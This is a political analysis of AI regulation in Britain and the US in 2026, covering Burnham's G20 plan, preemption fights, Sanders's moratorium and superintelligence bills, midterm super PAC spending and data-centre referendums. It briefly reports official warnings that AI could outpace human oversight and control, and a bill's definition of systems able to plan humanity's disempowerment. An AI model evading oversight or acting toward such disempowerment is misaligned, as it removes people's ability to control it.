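On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham. The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times). Burnham added that attackers had probably used AI tools in a cyberattack that forced part of the benefits system offline the week before.

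Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the institute is to publish draft international standards.

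This is still far from what Sobel asked for. Burnham wants to keep the most advanced AI under control, while the bill would stop companies from building the most dangerous kind. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent but proposed no law requiring it. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that an international agreement would come before any dedicated British law, so Labour's 2024 promise remains unfulfilled.

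The order of events fits the idea that backbenchers prompted the prime minister to act, but other causes look at least as strong. At the committee Burnham relied on the institute's letter and the cyberattack. He had put Narayan in the Cabinet before Sobel introduced his bill, though he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to do so (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). The campaigners may have most clearly influenced his choice of method, since Sobel and the letter's signatories had both called for using the G20 before Burnham promised to use it at his party's conference. But the G20 presidency was the obvious opportunity for any British leader seeking a global agreement.

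### Where the parties stand

Labour's leadership wants growth from AI and supports international rules, but for now it does not want a British law regulating AI developers. Much of the party and its unions want more regulation. In September the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, unanimously called for an independent AI regulator able to fine companies, and for protection of public data from American technology firms. According to Hansen, Labour's conference put a similar motion on its priority list but ran out of time to debate it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence but said he did not want "a ban on innovation".

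Conservatives can claim credit for Bletchley and the institute. In the Lords, a speaker defending that record criticised Labour for failing to deliver the binding rules it had promised or to give business confidence (Westminster Brief). The two complaints point towards different policies, since many businesses would like fewer rules. Towler, a former head of press for Reform UK, looked for a Conservative philosophy of AI and found only an attitude to regulation. He is a rival, but the Conservatives' record partly supports his view.

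The Liberal Democrats have been more consistent. In their 2024 manifesto, they proposed a single regulatory framework for AI across all sectors and common global standards for testing it. Their peer Lord Clement-Jones favours the approach of Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose committee on embryo research in the 1980s led to a law and a specialist regulator (Parallel Parliament). The Greens, in their 2024 manifesto, called for precautionary regulation of AI and protection of artists' and writers' intellectual property.

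SNP politicians signed the September letter. Their party governs Scotland, whose 2021 AI strategy promised "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI. Westminster makes most of the relevant law, so the SNP can ask for strict rules without having to write them. Plaid Cymru is in a similar position. Its MP Lake wants binding regulation of the most powerful systems and welcomed Burnham's plan (Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*).

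Reform UK, Nigel Farage's radical right party, can attack Labour more easily on energy than on safety. It opposes Britain's net zero emissions target, and Towler's main practical objection to Labour's plan is that it combines power-hungry data centres with clean electricity in a country where industrial power is already expensive. Germany's AfD makes a similar argument. Reform has also promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media, so it would probably distrust a powerful AI regulator too.

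### Consensus, or a pause before the parties separate

These events could mean that senior British politicians agree about catastrophic risk and will keep it out of party conflict. A Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour one now relies on its advice. The House of Lords Library records that both governments acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI and supported work to reduce it. When Davey raised AI security, Burnham invited MPs from all sides to join the discussion. Embryo research is an encouraging precedent, because MPs settled it in a free vote, without party instructions, and it never became a party issue.

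The parties may instead agree because none has yet had to vote for a rule that would make a company cancel a model or take its investment elsewhere. Disputes over growth, data centres and dependence on American companies look much more like ordinary politics than the shared concern about safety does. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) argues that Britain can't treat AI as a harm to resist, because its economy depends heavily on American technology investment, and recommends sharing the gains and protecting workers. Hansen wants Labour to confront the same American companies. Voters may also push the parties towards different positions, since NatCen, a social research institute, finds that people with right-wing views are more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh their concerns.

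The second reading seems more convincing for the economy and the first for catastrophic risk, but the two issues can't stay separate for long. Any law strict enough to prevent a catastrophe would restrict the companies whose investment ministers want. A dispute over such a law might divide Labour more than it divided Labour from the Conservatives, as Europe once divided the Conservatives. Within Labour, Hansen and LabourList already disagree about American companies.

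A failure at the G20 could make that dispute happen sooner. The group decides by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press (2026)). If the Manchester summit produces nothing, Burnham will have less than two years before the next general election, due by August 2029, to decide whether Britain should legislate alone. Labour MPs who want him to do so can cite the party's manifesto in support.

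## The split inside both American parties

In Britain, supporters of a ban on superintelligence lobbied the prime minister, whose government controls most of Parliament's time. American politicians who disagree with their party leaders about AI depend on those leaders less than British politicians do. Voters choose each party's candidates in primary elections, and in many states people who don't belong to the party can vote in them. Turnout is low, so a candidate with a committed following can win a primary against the leadership's wishes. A British party leader can stop a rebellious MP from standing for the party again, but no American leader can do that to a senator. Third parties have little chance of winning, so critics of a new technology usually argue inside the two large ones.

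Party leaders still decide most of what comes to a vote, especially in the House of Representatives. A faction can introduce any bill and attract attention with it, but usually needs the leaders' consent to pass it.

Factions of the two parties formed alliances before the argument over AI began. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, recall that both parties admired technology companies in the internet's early years and later split along the usual party lines over privacy. Then populists on both sides turned against the largest companies. Republican senator Josh Hawley worked with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on competition law, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal worked with Republican Marsha Blackburn on children's online safety.

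Saunders sorts the politicians, donors and advisers who argue about AI into four groups, with supporters and critics in each party. He does not claim that voters divide in the same way.

### Republicans

Donald Trump wants the United States to build AI as fast as it can. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026, he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). A week later he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. He may not have meant the word in its technical sense, because he had told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on the grounds that "artificial" made it sound fake. Trump has accepted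 at least one safeguard, an order he signed in June that lets developers voluntarily share new models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

The best argument on Trump's side is that if American companies stop and Chinese companies do not, the most capable systems will be Chinese and the danger will remain. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, used this argument against a moratorium, although he supports safeguards that companies run themselves. David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, added an economic argument in November 2025, warning that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Trump is not the best person to make the argument about China, however, because in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia,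 the leading maker of AI chips, sell some powerful ones to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, also wants to beat China, but he doesn't trust technology companies to do it. He wants to cut off China's access to American chips and expel Chinese citizens from American laboratories. "We're not doomers," he said in September, adding that this did not mean letting technology executives do whatever they want.

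Hawley talks more about household bills and who is liable when an AI system does harm. On 11 November 2026 he became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centres. His spokesman said the pause should last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates won't rise (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, had said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums (Newsweek, 2026, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*).

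Religious and family groups object most to what chatbots do to children and family life. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy is unpopular because his main adviser represents an industry whose interests conflict with those of Trump's voters. Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, child-safety campaigners and workers instead.

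The name of Humans First, an activist group on the populist right, recalls Trump's slogan "America First". CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* used the phrase "humans first" to describe what the two men wanted from AI. Critics in both parties can use the phrase because it commits them to very little.

Some conservatives share these fears but distrust the remedies. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a campaigner for limited government agreed with Sanders about lost jobs, privacy and the power of Silicon Valley, but was reluctant to call for new rules because he thinks sweeping government interventions usually create more problems than they solve. Others think the fears are exaggerated. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accuses Hawley of giving up long-term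 prosperity for short-term popularity, and blames high electricity bills on politicians who failed to modernise the grid. Another column on the site defended Trump's unpopular stance by quoting Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British statesman, who held that a representative should use his own judgment rather than simply follow voters' opinion (Townhall (2026)). The columnist still accepted the need for some specific rules, such as ones to stop chatbots from telling troubled teenagers how to hurt themselves.

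### Democrats

In late 2025 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, talked mostly about jobs, robot soldiers and the power of billionaires. By September 2026 he was putting more weight on loss of control over AI, arguing that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing representative from New York, concentrates on data centres and says companies are raising families' electricity bills to pay for their own expansion. Greg Casar of Texas chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main organisation of left-wing Democrats in the House.

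Sanders answers the argument about China by pointing out that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, negotiated nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union because both sides had reason to fear the weapons. His ally Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, which is a smaller step than a ban. Arms control is an imperfect comparison because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a company is training in a data centre.

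Other Democrats reject a pause outright. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed with Trump's interior secretary that a moratorium on data centres would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

Dave Vorland's *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, which Saunders reviews, makes the fullest centre-left case against hostility to technology. Vorland, a former Biden defence official, thinks the Democrats lost working-class voters and young men by attacking companies whose products voters like. In a November 2025 poll he cites, the seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability of plus 34 points, while "Big Tech" as a category scored minus 2. In another, from August 2024, about 87 per cent of respondents wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency,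 to focus on data security, and only 29 per cent wanted it to focus on suing Meta over its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp.

Vorland's publisher, the Chamber of Progress, has technology companies as partners. Saunders advises scepticism about the framing but thinks the pattern is real. The polls also predate the 2026 backlash against data centres. They are better evidence that voters don't want the government to break up popular companies than that voters will tolerate a data centre nearby.

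### Preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, forced politicians to choose. They can praise both innovation and safety until they have to vote on whether to override California's AI rules.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats wanted states to be able to protect consumers, while many Republicans objected to Washington telling states what to do. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, made the same objection as those Republicans when the idea returned later that year.

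The margin overstated how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted with the 99 once it was clear he would lose. In September he published a "light-touch" framework that again aimed to prevent "burdensome" state rules (Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*).

In November 2025 Trump demanded one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025)). Congress did not pass one, so on 11 December he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority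 to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Schneier thinks the order upset the usual alignment of populist Republicans and Democrats who defended institutions, because it plainly served a wealthy industry against the wishes of voters in both parties.

The order also had practical effects. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

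The first serious attempt at a deal came in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, the largest developers would have faced mandatory audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

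On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, Trahan changed the bill to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws survive. For example, if the federal law gave developers fifteen days to report an incident, a state's three-day deadline would stand but a thirty-day deadline would not. Under the earlier version, the fifteen-day deadline would apply everywhere. Obernolte had not accepted the change by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

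Beyond wanting to avoid regulation, the industry argues for one national rule because state requirements can conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gives the example of states that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue based on its assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption.

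Some Republicans in state government disagree with Schruers. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to Washington and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He opposed even a temporary federal override of state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." So preemption has divided Republicans more than Democrats, and the argument is partly about federalism, which Republicans cared about long before AI.

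### The bills on data centres and superintelligence

Sanders has introduced the two bills that would do the most to slow AI down. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary for investors, lists the bills' supporters. The table shows both bills alongside two less drastic ones, each sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican.

| Bill | Main sponsors | House co-sponsors | Main effect |
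|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | 20 Democrats, no Republicans | Stops construction and upgrading of AI data centres |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | 12 Democrats, no Republicans | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI |
| GRID Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Senate bill | Makes data centres use their own power sources |
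| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Not counted here | Regulates the largest developers and limits state rules |

Sanders's moratorium bill covers sites of more than 20 megawatts that have equipment typical of AI, and sites that companies use to develop or run AI on a large scale. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the gains, let communities veto sites, and made builders provide union jobs. Those laws would amount to much of the left's economic programme. Hawley also calls for a "moratorium", but his could end after a single law with a guarantee about electricity rates.

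*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would ban in two ways. The first definition covers any system that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which resembles the test in Alex Sobel's British bill. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Current models already do this on many tasks, so the second definition might cover products people already use.

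The bill would also pause work on every system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued its rules. People who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and also wants limits on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". By November neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote on the bill.

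### Where the alliance of left and right ends

On 15 September 2026 Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. They agreed that a few executives hold too much power over a dangerous technology and that the government should slow them down. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan 2026), Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted to deny China American chips. Bannon also wanted the president to act alone because Congress would take too long.

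They therefore disagree about which part of the government should act and whether China is a partner or an enemy. Labour law and culture also divide the two camps. Few Republicans would vote for a bill that required union jobs, and Hawley announced his moratorium in a list of Republican priorities that almost no Democrat would support, which also included ending public funding for Planned Parenthood, the country's best-known abortion provider. Saunders finds the same pattern in earlier disputes, where critics on the left and right described the villain similarly but proposed different remedies.

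In Congress, the alliance has been better at blocking measures, such as the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, than at writing rules. In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican bill to stop data centres from raising household bills, but Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it too weak (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The bill would have required state regulators to hold hearings on new standards but not to adopt them, according to American Journal News, a partisan site (*Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026). Each party wanted credit for protecting customers and did not want to give the other a victory before an election.

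The clearest test came on 1 December, when the House voted 249 to 176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for power lines, energy projects and data centres. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent voted for it. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had urged Democrats to vote against it.

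Only 11 Republicans voted against the permitting overhaul, mostly because they feared that companies would use government power to take private land (Lott (2026), in *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over*). Most Democratic opponents objected to weaker environmental reviews and the loss of consultation with Native American tribes. The majority in favor of building included members of both parties.

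The vote is an imperfect measure of senators' views on AI because the bill covers many kinds of project. It also orders federal regulators to protect customers from the electricity costs of data centres, which Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave as a reason for supporting it (Neenan (2026), in *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*). A vote on data centres alone might have gone differently, but senators did not get one. Republicans blocked a vote on an amendment by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, to ban data centres on public land (Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026)).

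The most likely joint success is a restriction on selling advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries both want to add one to the annual defence bill. It would give Bannon part of what he wants, but it would limit Chinese companies while leaving American ones free to continue developing AI.

### Who moved first

Among Democrats, the party's left acted on AI before its leaders did. In December 2025, Sanders warned that AI could leave workers without jobs (Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). When he introduced the moratorium bill on 25 March 2026, most legislators in both parties rejected the idea. Three months later, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, called for a national moratorium (Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). Sanders and Casar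 announced their superintelligence bill on 3 September. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI on 16 September, and two governors who may run for president, Gavin Newsom of California and Wes Moore of Maryland, announced measures of their own within about a week (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). By then, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on regulating AI.

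Party leaders may have been responding to events more than following Sanders. Warren, Newsom and Moore acted within days of the AI companies' call for a slowdown, and less than two months before an election. Fear of the industry's money had probably held some politicians back, as *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) suggests. Joe Biden had also acted on catastrophic risk before Sanders, with an executive order almost three years before the superintelligence bill. Sanders is also an unusual insurgent, because he has run for president twice and can get national coverage for almost anything he proposes.

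Among Republicans, Trump acted first, and he pushed for faster AI development. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and most of the populists' campaigns since then have been reactions to his policies. Hawley called for a moratorium only after the party's heavy losses in November, and no Republican leader in Congress has joined him.

Democratic leaders will control the timetable from January 2027, and they have not said whether they will hold votes on either of Sanders's bills. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a position on the committee.

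## What the 2026 US midterm elections showed

Factions in both parties were arguing over AI in Congress when Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors on 3 November 2026. AI entered the midterms in three ways. Rival donor groups spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates, voters in ten states decided local questions about data centres, and exit pollsters asked people how much AI had influenced their vote.

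All of this is harder to interpret because Democrats won almost everywhere. Soon after the election, The New Republic counted 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats for them and called the result their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Many candidates would have won or lost regardless of their views on AI.

### Who spent the money

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, copied the approach of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent $133 million in 2024 and helped to defeat several sitting Democrats. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

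The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks technology companies' political spending. Its super PAC Think Big supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A third, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

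Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival Public First network. It wants developers of the most advanced AI to disclose safety risks, the government to limit chip exports, and states to keep their own AI laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit, Public First Action, but was not the only large donor. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, $20 million of it in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave money on the condition that the group not spend it on elections, according to HR NEWS (2026). The condition has less effect than it seems to, because a gift for the non-profit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and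 Defending Our Values for Republicans.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked politicians they saw as allies of the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance launched in June with money from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and academics, and it wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups raised AI in their advertisements. Curi (2026) notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two bigger networks largely avoided the subject in their television and online advertisements.

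The side that wanted more AI regulation spent more than the industry side. By 6 November, a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI politics, had counted $44.4 million for the regulation side, which includes the attack groups, and $27.9 million for the industry side, as Gage reports. The tracker is based on Federal Election Commission filings. Other counts are higher. Citation Needed puts the Leading the Future network alone at $37.3 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by the group's own count, more than $63 million for Public First. Such totals may include grants to other committees and advertisements that do not ask for votes. Elon Musk spent far more than either network, at over $445 million.

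### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had written one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature, and Leading the Future named him as its first target. Think Big attacked him early, and Bores used the attacks to present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared. Think Big reported in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that it had spent $6.47 million against him by 10 June, and Jobs and Democracy PAC reported in its own *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that it had spent $3.90 million for him by then. More than two-thirds of Public First's money for Bores came in the last two weeks before the vote on 23 June.

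Reports put the final spending against Bores at about $8 million but disagree on the spending for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, which HR NEWS divides into about $13.2 million for him and $8.2 million against. Fortune (2026) reports $19 million for him and $8 million against. Election filings up to 1 December show $15.03 million for him (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026) and $8.16 million against (Transformer, *Think Big*, 2026).

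The reports agree about the money spent against Bores but differ about the money spent for him, partly because Fortune also counted super PACs outside the Public First network. Two of these, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent about $2.5 million by 4 June. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, and Dream NYC drew on staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

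The difference between $13.2 million and $15.03 million may come from how spending was reported in the filings. In an August letter to the Federal Election Commission, *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026), Jobs and Democracy PAC said that a refunded advertising purchase had stayed in its quarterly report at the original price because of how the filing software works. The letter does not name the candidate. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists a $294,142 digital advertising purchase for Bores six times within three days. These could be six payments or fewer payments reported more than once.

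Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Bores's outside supporters together spent about twice as much for him, roughly $16 million to $19 million. But according to Birnbaum and Allison, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million towards the candidacy of Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher. Governor Kathy Hochul also endorsed Lasher. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 per cent and Bores 35 per cent.

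Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it is unclear whether its money made the difference, because Lasher was the favourite and had the support of the party establishment. Bores says the attacks drew attention to AI, and a sympathiser told Axios that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. The industry gained little in policy, because Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and said he would not take direction from either of the "two big AI companies".

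The spending may still have deterred other legislators. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who had introduced AI legislation and faced a candidate backed by Think Big, said that such money has a "chilling effect" on lower levels of government. In May, however, he and 51 other state senators voted for a bill that would require outside audits of developers.

After the Bores primary, both networks spent much less on close contests. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis.

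### Which candidates won

At least 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, but many ran in safe districts or states. Gage identifies three competitive races that the network chose for the general election, and it lost all three. The biggest was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The network spent between $3.2 million and $5.2 million there, depending on the count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

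Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten won. The Democrats did well, and they included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado. Most of the Republicans lost. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI regulation, Republicans who supported it should have done better.

In several races, groups on the industry and regulation sides took opposite positions.

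| Contest | Industry side | Regulation side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Against Bores | For Bores | Bores lost |
| Florida 25 | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | For Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1 | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | Against Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1 | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
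| Arizona 1 | For Jay Feely (Republican), in the primary | Against Feely, in the general election | Feely lost |

Republicans lost all four general elections, including the one in which the regulation side supported the Republican. The two networks supported the same candidate in Oklahoma, where American Mission and Defending Our Values both spent money on Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate.

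The attack groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed six and five politicians respectively, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the total was ten. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. They included Roger Marshall of Kansas, despite his support for local moratoriums on data centres.

Jimmy Gomez, the only Democrat among the ten, gives the attack groups their best evidence that they affected results, because a Democratic wave does not explain why a sitting Democrat lost in Los Angeles. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. But this is one seat, and an incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

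### Local votes on data centres

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio.

The measures ranged from non-binding questions to bans. Downe Township, New Jersey, asked voters if they "support data centers" being built there, and 87 per cent said no. The result put pressure on local officials, but they could still approve a project because the question was non-binding. Voters in Maine approved a binding 180-day moratorium.

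An article that the news site TPM republished from The Conversation also mentions an "outright ban" on data centres in Ohio, but this was a local measure, not a statewide one. Statewide restrictions are more likely to come from governors. The insurer Allianz estimates that Democratic governors who support full or conditional moratoriums put 47 gigawatts of planned projects at risk, according to The New Republic.

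Forty out of 41 is striking, but these places aren't a random sample of the country. Communities usually vote on data centres because someone wants to build one there or residents fear that someone will. Many of these voters probably became involved because of a building site, as the anti-nuclear winegrowers at Wyhl did.

The measures also let people oppose a data centre without changing their party, as referendums on EU treaties did for opponents of integration. They therefore can't show that AI moved votes between parties. Downe Township is in a congressional district that Trump won by 15 points in 2024, so many of those who answered no must have been Republicans.

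That district, New Jersey's 2nd, did change hands. Republican Jeff Van Drew, who had won it by 17 points in 2024, lost by three to Zack Mullock, the Democratic mayor of Cape May. A company is building an AI data centre in Vineland, in the same county as Downe Township. One of its developers had called Van Drew's support "critical". Van Drew later withdrew his public backing, but Mullock attacked him for his earlier support. Local campaigners saw "Republicans for Mullock" signs, and Mullock's vote share was highest in that county.

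Mullock himself is unsure how much the data centre mattered. He told The New Republic that voters most often asked whether he would be a decent human being, with the cost of living a distant second. Many also complained about the war in Iran. He thinks the data centre helped mainly because it brought together other worries, including corruption and the power of large technology companies.

### What voters told the exit pollsters

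In the NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial factor in their vote and 33 per cent said they were a major one. The widely reported claim that AI mattered a great deal to 56 per cent of voters came from adding these two figures. Voters who called AI and data centres crucial voted for Democrats by 66 per cent to 31.

When pollsters ask about each factor in turn, people can call any number of them crucial or major. In the same poll, corruption got 90 per cent and the cost of living 89 per cent, which together with AI's share adds up to 235 per cent. Someone who voted almost entirely because of grocery prices could easily also call AI a major factor, especially after months of news about it. The answers show that voters regarded AI as a serious matter, but not which other priorities they would have given up for it.

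AI looks much less important to voters when they have to choose among issues than it did in the exit poll. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to name the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. Only 1 per cent chose AI first, and 3 per cent chose it second. Cost of living came first or second for 46 per cent, and political corruption for 29 per cent. The poll predates the warnings from AI companies in September, so the share choosing AI may have grown by November, but it would have taken a very large increase to match the impression left by the exit poll.

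The Democrats' lead among voters who called AI crucial also doesn't show how much the issue helped the party. These voters were 23 per cent of the electorate and favoured Democrats by 35 points, so they added 0.23 × 35, or about 8 points, to the party's national lead. But that figure includes loyal Democrats who were angry about AI along with everything else the Trump administration had done. Measuring AI's effect would require knowing how many of these voters would otherwise have voted Republican or stayed at home, which the exit poll didn't measure.

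Neither party has yet established a clear reputation on AI, since 43 per cent of voters trusted neither on the issue. By contrast, The New Republic reports that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans on the economy, health care and corruption.

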